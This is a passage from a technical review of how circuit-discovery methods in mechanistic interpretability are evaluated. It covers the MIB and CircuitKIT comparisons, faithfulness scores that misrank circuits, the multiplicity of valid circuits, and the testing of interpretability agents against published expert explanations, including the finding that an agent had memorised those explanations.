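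The third team, led by Brunello, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method got a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen, where random circuits get 0.72. Exact edge patching has the same weakness, so success on the best-known circuit poorly predicted success in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best entry depended on which score was used. They did not compare running times, and no entry covered all 11 combinations. In November 2025, the hybrid ensemble had the best CPR on the leaderboard for the three combinations it covered. The organisers kept the leaderboard open for new entries.

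### Locating a variable

MIB has a second track, for methods that locate a single variable in a network's activations, such as whether an addition carries a one. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that contains the variable, and the method identifies which features of which activation vector represent it. The test is an interchange intervention, the same kind of swap that InterpBench uses in training. For 17 + 25, swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in the activations, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the vector. No method convincingly found the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable. In the shared task, one team added non-linear steps to the training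 and raised accuracy on a task about cities, for instance from 75% to 84% for a city's continent in Llama. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the network.

### Running many methods side by side

Until recently, researchers often had to combine code from several projects to compare methods. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) brings 13 methods for finding circuits into one software library, CircuitKIT, released in July 2026. Six of them work across several families of language model, but the authors have so far validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

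They ran the six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, building circuits from whole heads and MLP layers. Three of the methods were ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. The fourth, EAP-GP, replaces EAP-IG's straight line between the two prompts with a path adapted to the network. IBCircuit learns a mask from clean prompts alone, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. The table shows each method's faithfulness under two kinds of ablation and the share it recovered of 15 heads from the published circuit.

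| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros | Published heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

CD-T's circuit is among the most faithful but shares no heads with the published one. Seth and colleagues take this as a reason to report several measures together. Part of the mismatch arises because the published circuit leaves out MLP layers, which make up 12 of CD-T's 15 highest-scoring components, so at most three heads could have matched. The faithfulness test was also lenient, because a circuit at this setting keeps about 70% of the network's components.

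ACDC's poor result has a similar explanation. The number of edges it keeps normally depends on its search, but here Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges into a fixed number of components. They attribute the low scores to that conversion, not to the search. The comparison also used only one random seed.

The type of ablation changes the order of the methods even within this one table. EAP-GP ties for first with corrupted values and comes second to last with zeros. The type of ablation also changed the order of the models when Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six of them. On IOI, the circuit in Gemma-2 scored 1.00 with corrupted values and 0.24 with zeros, while the circuit in Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 0.98 and 1.00.

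The library can also judge circuits without an answer key by putting them to use. In one experiment, Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of a Llama model that each method rated least important, then measured how well the model still answered yes/no questions. Removing the part chosen with IBCircuit preserved 99% of the original accuracy, compared with 57% for EAP-IG and 52% for a random selection. Across ten ways of rating components, those with higher faithfulness under corrupted values tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result covers one model on one task, and they report that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks. They recommend measuring the effect of an intervention directly instead of inferring it from a faithfulness score.

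## Whether a higher faithfulness score means a better circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks methods by the faithfulness of their circuits, and programs such as ACDC use a similar score to decide which edges to keep. Both uses assume that, of two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher score is the better account of the network. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 using known circuits, which earlier studies had used to test search methods.

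### Rival circuits of equal size

They began with 14 reference circuits, ten of which are built-in circuits from InterpBench. The other four are published circuits in language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym. The Acronym circuit consists of eight attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to predict the letters of an acronym. For each reference circuit, the team made variants of the same size by removing some of its parts and adding the same number from elsewhere in the network. Their version of the IOI circuit has 963 edges, and its variants have between 1 and 722 of them swapped. They made 30 random variants at each of six levels of swapping, so IOI has 180 variants, which form 16,110 pairs.

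Every circuit gets two scores. The first, faithfulness ($F_a$), is the negative of the average KL divergence from the full network's output on 100 prompts, so higher is better. The subscript $a$ is the type of ablation (resampling, mean or zero). The second score, $Q$, is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full network's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of answers that name a later year. $Q$ always uses resampling, whatever ablation $F_a$ uses, with values from three different source prompts for each prompt.

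Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B).$$

In one real case, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time, compared with 96% for a circuit of the same size found by EAP-IG. Yet the EAP-IG circuit had the higher faithfulness score under resampling.

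For example, suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4. One circuit gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The first circuit picks the same name as the network, but its KL divergence is 0.56 because it is far too confident. The second picks the wrong name, but its divergence is only 0.05. The second circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness, while the first scores better on $Q$.

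### How often the score picks the worse circuit

The table gives the share of pairs of rival circuits that faithfulness misranked on the four language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
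| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, using the faithfulness score under zero ablation to choose the better of two circuits is about as accurate as choosing at random. Error rates vary even more across the InterpBench networks, from 0.7% to 16.3% under resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% under zero ablation. Resampling has the lowest error rate on all 14 tasks, partly because $Q$ also uses resampling.

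Random swaps might produce strange circuits that no one would need to choose between in practice. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing (SP) 30 times per task on different sets of prompts, fixing every circuit at exactly the reference size, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. Under resampling on the four language-model tasks, ranking by faithfulness was wrong for 13.2% of the pairs from SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Replacing KL divergence with another metric changed the overall rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

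EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate here even though its circuits are good. They match the network on 98% of IOI answers on average and get 99.7% on Greater-Than, so they differ little and their order is easy to reverse. On the InterpBench networks, only 2.5% of EAP-IG pairs are misranked, but many of its circuits there have exactly the same $Q$, and a tie never counts as a misranking. The rates therefore depend heavily on which circuits are compared and do not measure how reliable a method is.

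### Near-ties and large losses

On most of the language-model tasks, $Q$ comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three source prompts each), so the smallest possible difference is a third of a percentage point. A pair counts as misranked however small the difference is. This table shows how much was at stake in the misranked pairs on those tasks:

| Circuits compared | Ablation | Misranked pairs | Median loss (points) | Pairs losing 5 points or more |
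|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals made by swapping | Resampling | 2,879 | 1.00 | 333 |
| Rivals made by swapping | Mean | 7,824 | 3.00 | 2,968 |
| Rivals made by swapping | Zero | 16,234 | 14.11 | 10,607 |
| Circuits from search methods | Resampling | 959 | 0.67 | 36 |
| Circuits from search methods | Mean | 1,467 | 1.00 | 136 |
| Circuits from search methods | Zero | 2,192 | 1.67 | 506 |

For circuits from search methods under resampling, the usual case in practice, the median loss is two answers in 300. A gap that small could easily disappear or reverse on new prompts, in which case the ranking was not wrong. Of the 5,316 pairs, 36 (0.7%) were misranked with a loss of five points or more. The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often a researcher would choose a much worse circuit.

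The results for mean and zero ablation are harder to dismiss. Nearly two thirds of the misranked rivals under zero ablation lose at least five points. In one Acronym pair, the published circuit agreed with the network on 88% of answers and a circuit from SP on only 38%, yet the SP circuit ranked higher on faithfulness under mean ablation.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts that remain. For instance, a name mover head in the IOI circuit computes its query from the residual stream, which components outside the circuit also write to. If ablation replaces their outputs with those from another prompt, the head may attend to a different word even though the head itself has not changed. A circuit could then score well because its parts still work with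 the replaced inputs, even if the network relies more on other parts.

To test this, the team took 100 pairs from the search methods, each misranked on both sets of prompts and with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the full network's original values on some of the ablated connections, grouped by the node that receives them. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs it worked at the 5% level, where the typical restoration covered 17 connections into a single node.

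So a few inputs can decide which circuit looks more faithful. It is less clear whether distorted inputs caused the original errors, because the team made up to 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched random controls. They also did not report how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. If two scores are close, many small changes might reverse their order in either direction. The broad restorations are especially weak evidence because restoring every ablated connection would turn both circuits back into the full network, so much of the difference between them may already be gone at the 80% level.

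Distortion also explains some of the results better than others. When $F$ uses resampling, $F$ and $Q$ use the same ablation, so both scores measure the circuits in the same kind of distorted context. They can still disagree because they use different prompts, or because one compares probabilities and the other compares answers, as in the example with "Mary" and "John". Distortion may contribute to the disagreement in these cases, but it isn't needed to explain it.

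When $F$ uses zeros or averages, a misranking means that $F$'s ablation and resampling rank two circuits differently, and Geng and colleagues treat resampling's ranking as correct. Measuring $Q$ with zeros would have produced a different set of errors. Some of their results support the choice of resampling. By their measure, the built-in circuits match their networks on 97% to 100% of answers, and the average for IOI rivals falls from 99% with one edge swapped to 66% with a fifth of the edges swapped. But $Q$ is less sensitive in one InterpBench network, where rivals with three quarters of their edges swapped still match the network on 90% of answers.

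$Q$ also measures only behaviour, and the team acknowledges that a circuit could match the network's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Their results show that selecting circuits by faithfulness is an unreliable way to find the one that best reproduces the network's answers, particularly with zero ablation, but not how often it leads to the wrong mechanism.

When a network is usually right, a circuit can match most of its answers without reproducing its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines the errors separately and reports that one circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of them. A full account of how the network produces its output would have to cover those errors too.

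### Whether there is one right circuit

Marking a method against a reference circuit assumes that there is one correct circuit to find. This can fail even in a network with three hidden units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses an example in which two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and a third computes $x$ itself. The output is

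$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x = x.$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, setting any one unit to zero changes the output to either 0 or $2x$. A search that removes one unit at a time will therefore keep all three. It will miss the two smallest circuits, which are the first unit by itself and the third unit by itself.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

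Each circuit also had many possible explanations. XOR can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. For each circuit, the team counted the ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity, and found about 536 on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

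The network has only 18 connections between neurons, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and many of the explanations may differ only slightly. But when the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so results from toy networks may overestimate how many explanations a language model would have.

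Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 itself. They learned a circuit for IOI by gradient descent, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. They also found an IOI circuit with just three edges, and still found good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

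They conclude that the network normally contains several mechanisms that can each do the task alone, but another explanation is possible. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. So the second circuit works perfectly in isolation, but most of it fails when the rest of the network is running. Perhaps the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential. Or perhaps the second circuit works only when everything around it is replaced with zeros, which would be an extreme form of context distortion.

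The search method makes the second possibility plausible. It adjusts thousands of switches until the remaining edges do the task, which is to choose between two names. Subnetwork Probing, which also learns its switches, had made some progress even on a network with shuffled weights. Chen and colleagues report that other search methods also find alternative circuits, so their result isn't specific to one program. Their result establishes that high accuracy under zero ablation cannot identify a unique circuit. The stronger claim that the network uses both circuits in normal operation needs evidence from the intact network.

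The number of alternative circuits may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Other subsets were often sufficient to produce the answer when the model's confidence in it was low, and less often when its confidence was high.

### Different circuits, same computation

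Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and got 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, as if the model handled each kind of token in a specialised way.

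The team then tested every circuit on every kind of token. The edges found with one kind generally helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared were enough to get at least 99% of the performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. The researchers concluded that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and that small differences in the prompts affect which one it picks. As a check, they trained small networks that used different components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

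Whether a test detects such differences depends on whether it keeps only the chosen edges or every edge that leaves a chosen node. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every edge raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Geng and colleagues had to keep every edge for the InterpBench networks, because their answer keys specify which nodes to keep and the networks don't run properly without all of those nodes' outputs. This turned one reference list of 30 edges into a circuit of 587. The extra edges make it less surprising that, in all ten cases, EAP-IG's circuits matched the networks' answers on average at least as well as built-in circuits of the same size.

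Other changes to the prompts do seem to change the computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI with a different number of people or a different sentence structure. A circuit that EAP-IG found on one variant often failed on the other. In all three models, for some pairs of IOI variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. A known circuit for "the IOI task" may therefore be valid only for the sentence templates used to find it.

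### How much the result varies

A search might return different circuits each time because several circuits are valid, or because of noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits from EAP-IG and related methods vary. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

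They ran the search 100 times, each time on prompts redrawn at random from the same set, with repeats allowed. The average overlap between the circuits was only 0.56. It was higher with newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrased ones (0.80), although the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. Part of the variation comes from the network itself. Even when they measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, it typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

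Changing the settings had an even greater effect. On Greater-Than in a Llama model with a billion parameters, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full network on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better. On IOI in the same model, the overlap was as low as 0.071, but all of those circuits disagreed with the network on more than two thirds of the prompts, so we can't infer much from their low overlap about whether several good circuits exist.

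Méloux and colleagues make a similar distinction. More prompts or better estimates could reduce noise, but if several circuits are equally good, no amount of data will reduce them to one. Their experiments show that the results are unstable but don't measure how much each cause contributes. Some variation may also come from the faithfulness score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that dividing by the full network's effect on each prompt gives extreme values when that effect is small. The circuit then looks very unfaithful on those prompts even though it has no serious defect.

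### Earlier tests of the published circuits

The reference circuits had already done badly on stricter tests than faithfulness. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the five circuits that Conmy and colleagues had used and a sixth for continuing repeated text, called the induction circuit. They asked what would be true of an ideal circuit and turned the answers into three statistical tests:

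- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full network on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than edges on an irrelevant path added to the circuit at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
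|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very demanding because a circuit that is always worse than the network fails, however small the difference. Shi and colleagues therefore added easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, so the researchers who identified these circuits had found something real.

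The failures on minimality affect scoring more directly. The team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's without making either less faithful. Some of the surplus may come from the way Conmy and colleagues listed the edges rather than from the original research. Either way, recall against these lists penalises a method for leaving out edges that the circuit doesn't need. ACDC found only a quarter of the edges on the Greater-Than list, but perhaps half of those it missed were unnecessary.

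### What an answer key can still do

One response, which Méloux and colleagues describe as pragmatic, is to accept several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies seven choices that researchers make in an analysis, raises the same idea as the strongest objection to its own design. The objection is that if searches merely sample from a set of circuits that behave identically, disagreement between them shows only which circuits they happened to draw.

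On this view, the known circuit is one correct answer among several. A method can succeed without reproducing it, so a low AUC is much weaker evidence of failure than a high AUC is of success. This applies mainly to published circuits, because in an InterpBench network only the components in the chosen circuit should affect the output. Even then, different sets of edges between the right components are possible, which is a reason to score nodes as well as edges.

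Choosing the smallest circuit would not leave a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are all perfectly faithful, and the first two are tied for smallest.

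A further test can separate them. If $A$ is set to 0 when $X$ is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because $B$ is intact, but the circuit $\{A\}$ outputs 0. The circuit $\{B\}$ fails in the same way when $B$ is set to 0, so only $\{A, B\}$ predicts the network's response to both interventions. An answer key for this network should therefore contain both nodes, and a good test would check how a circuit responds to interventions as well as whether it gives the right output. The completeness test in the original IOI study had a similar purpose.

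Recent papers add other criteria. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures faithfulness but also how much ablating the circuit damages the intact network. It gives an example in which a method that finds the important parts late and then overshoots scores better on the benchmark's two metrics, CPR and CMD. *MechRL* checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a random circuit of the same size does not work, and that the circuit contains the components people had already found. The last check uses published circuits as supporting evidence, which suits their quality better than using them as an answer key.

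Extra criteria can conflict, however. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and differs from the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but different tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but changed from example to example. Whoever writes an answer key therefore has to decide whether consistency or specificity matters more.

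Researchers can also require a circuit to be stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. Their own average was 0.56. *CircuitKIT* (Seth and colleagues, 2026) includes stability as one of its six kinds of evaluation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a circuit will not change if the dataset changes by less than a set amount.

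A stable circuit can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake on every run. Repeated searches are more useful for improving the answer key. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. A key built this way could label those edges as required and the interchangeable ones as optional, so that a method would lose points for missing a required edge but not for its choice of optional ones.

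## AI agents compared with published expert explanations

The tests so far measure whether a program finds the right nodes and edges, leaving people to explain the circuit. Explanations are harder to grade because two good ones can differ in wording and level of detail. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, published in March 2026, Haklay and colleagues gave an AI agent the components of circuits that people had already located and explained, and compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the team later found several reasons to put less trust in that result.

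### How the agent works

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, with instructions and a few tools. It studies one component at a time, such as a single attention head, at a token position that the researchers specify. For each task it gets 20 prompts and can run three kinds of experiment:

- The logit lens shows which tokens a component's output would favour if the network turned it straight into a prediction. It computes $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where $h$ is the output, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the network's final normalisation step, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.
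- The attention tool reports how strongly a head attends to each earlier token.
- The patching tool performs activation patching on the component and reports how the probabilities of the next tokens change. The agent can write both prompts itself.

The agent begins with logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts and then works in rounds. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses about the component, and requests experiments to tell them apart, stating the purpose of each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results. The instructions require the agent to do some patching and to try new prompts as well as the supplied ones. Once it judges a hypothesis proved, it writes a short description of the component, with the supporting evidence. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

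One run in the appendix concerns head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the first results, the head attended from the final "to" to the person who was not giving, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87. The head might respond only to giving, find "the other person" after any verb, or simply attend to names early in the sentence. The agent tried sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name, if the name is human. Removing the head's normal output lowered the correct name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16.

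This is a reasonable account of what the head does on these sentences, but it wrongly attributes the choice of name to this head. Wang and colleagues had traced that choice to the S-inhibition heads by patching the connections into the name movers' queries. The agent could hardly have discovered this, because it studies each head separately and has no tool for patching a single connection. The agent also remarks in its conclusion that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the experiments tested.

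After the agent has described every component, Claude clusters the components by function and describes each cluster, without any further experiments. It handles each token position separately, as human researchers usually do, but this reveals part of the answer. In the IOI circuit, the previous token heads are the only ones that act at the word after the first "John", so their position alone is enough to group them.

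To test whether designing experiments helps, the team compared the agent with a one-shot baseline. In the baseline, Claude gets fixed results from all the tools on ten prompts, including patching with ten other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. It must explain the component in a single pass, without requesting more results.

### Six published analyses as the answer key

Haklay and colleagues used six analyses whose authors had described what the components do and grouped the components by function. In the Colored Objects task, the network is given a list of objects and must output the colour of one of them. In Entity Tracking, it is given sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and must later output what Box F contains.

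| Task | Network | Components | Expert clusters | Share in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity Tracking | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

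The 64 heads in Entity Tracking include some repeats, because one head belongs to three clusters and another to two.

A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads one of the system's explanations and picks the expert description that fits it best from those for the same circuit. It may pick the same description for several explanations. The team calculated three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of single components whose explanation the judge matches to the right expert cluster.
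- Cluster functionality accuracy tests the descriptions of whole clusters. For each of the system's clusters, the team took the share of components that belong to the expert cluster the judge picked, and then averaged these shares over all the clusters.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and compares only the groupings. An algorithm pairs the system's clusters with the experts' in the way that makes the most components agree, and the score is the share that do.

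Suppose a circuit had only the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and the two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), and the system wrongly grouped 10.0 with the negative name movers. Four of the five heads are in the right cluster, so the assignment accuracy is 0.8. If the judge matches the first cluster to the name movers and the second to the negative name movers, the cluster functionality accuracy is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If a poor description of the second cluster leads the judge to match it to the name movers too, the cluster functionality accuracy drops to (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67, while the assignment accuracy stays the same.

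Haklay and colleagues compared an agent, which let Claude design its own experiments, with a one-shot baseline. They analysed every component three times and clustered each set of explanations five times. Both systems got what the researchers call relatively high scores, though they usually fell short of a perfect match with the experts. The agent did about as well as the baseline, with no consistent gain.

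The marking may be too coarse to show a difference. A system that gave every component the description of the largest cluster would get 67% of the components right on Greater-Than and 63% on Entity Tracking. On Greater-Than, one expert cluster contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs, so a system could reproduce the grouping without understanding anything about years. A vague or partly wrong explanation can also pass if it is closer to the right description than to any other. For example, the agent's account of head 9.9 would probably pass because it is plainly about outputting the recipient's name.

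Agents have also tried to explain single features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network, with mixed results. *automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an agent with tools only matched the scores of Delphi, a program that explains features without running experiments. Human experts scored lower than both. But *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that refined their explanations through experiments predicted the activity of difficult-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. Experiments may help most when the first impression is wrong, which may be less common in circuits that became well known because someone could explain them.

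### Doubtful expert labels

When the agent and the experts disagree, the experts may be wrong. The researchers who analysed IOI in Pythia-160M called head 2.6 a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them.

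This makes the label doubtful as a general description, but it doesn't refute the original claim, which was about the head's role in IOI sentences. A head could reliably attend to the previous token in those sentences and do something else in other text. The marking scheme can't record that distinction, because it counts any explanation that doesn't match the label as an error.

The evidence on Entity Tracking is stronger because it comes from the task itself. The published analysis groups 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the text. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples in three ways. They counted how often a head attended most to the right object, how often the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first, and how often patching the head raised the right object's probability by at least one percentage point. A proper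 value fetcher should score high on the first count and low on the other two. These are five of the heads:

| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching helps the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half the examples. For five heads, the output favoured a wrong object more than half the time. The patching results are less damaging, since even the worst head hindered the right answer in only 18% of cases. Many of these heads may help a little on average without doing what the label describes. Because this cluster contains 40 of the 64 entries in the answer key, a system that described such heads accurately could lose many marks.

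Some labels are also hard to match because the expert descriptions overlap. The Pythia circuit has a "negative name mover" head and a "negative copy suppression" head, each in its own cluster. According to the published descriptions, both attend from the end of the sentence to earlier names and lower those names' logits. An agent could describe one of them accurately, and the judge would still have to guess which expert description it should match. Published circuits may also list the wrong edges. Researchers can test an edge by removing it, but deciding whether two heads deserve different names is partly subjective.

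### Memorised answers

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access. It named the original paper and listed heads by number. The printed answer correctly places all 16 heads from five of the six clusters, adds two wrong ones to the duplicate token heads, and omits the two negative name movers. The agent had therefore seen most of the published explanation before the test.

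Claude's memory of the published findings was easy to overlook during the experiments. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original terms, although the one-shot version did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on IOI despite this knowledge, so an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model is working without memory.

The judge, GPT-5, could also recall the circuit, though less accurately. It named two of the three name movers correctly but mislabeled duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 as previous token heads. This could matter because the agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. Unless someone removes such details first, a judge that can recall the circuit could match the number without using the explanation.

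Claude did not recognise Entity Tracking in any of several attempts, but it guessed a plausible mechanism from one example. Claude guessed that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the links, and late heads look up the box in the question and copy its object. The published analysis describes broadly the same mechanism. But Claude suggested that retrieval in similar circuits typically happens in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29, and it did not mention the separate heads that pass on the object's position. A judge choosing among four descriptions would not penalise such errors much. Well-studied tasks tend to have fairly obvious solutions, so a model can guess much of the answer without having read it.

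To separate memory from reasoning, the team corrupted the experimental results on IOI and watched how the scores changed. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}.$$

Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves this value to "lamp". With $\alpha = 0.5$, each word gets about 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.8$, "Mary" gets about 0.18 and "lamp" about 0.72. Increasing the noise should make a system that relied on the evidence perform worse, but would not affect one that relied only on memory.

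Both systems got much worse when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so they do use the evidence. Below 0.7, their scores hardly changed. They may have relied on memory, or they may have compared several prompts and seen the pattern despite moderate noise. This second explanation is possible because real results point to the right name in prompt after prompt, while shuffled ones point to unrelated words.

Even the collapse at high noise does not show how much the agent relies on memory in a normal run. Its instructions tell it to base its conclusions only on the experimental results, so scrambled results could lead it to a wrong answer even if it has memorized the right one. A more direct control would be to give the agent real results but a false layer and head number. If its explanation changed to fit the false number, that would be strong evidence of recall.

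### Scoring clusters by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the network.

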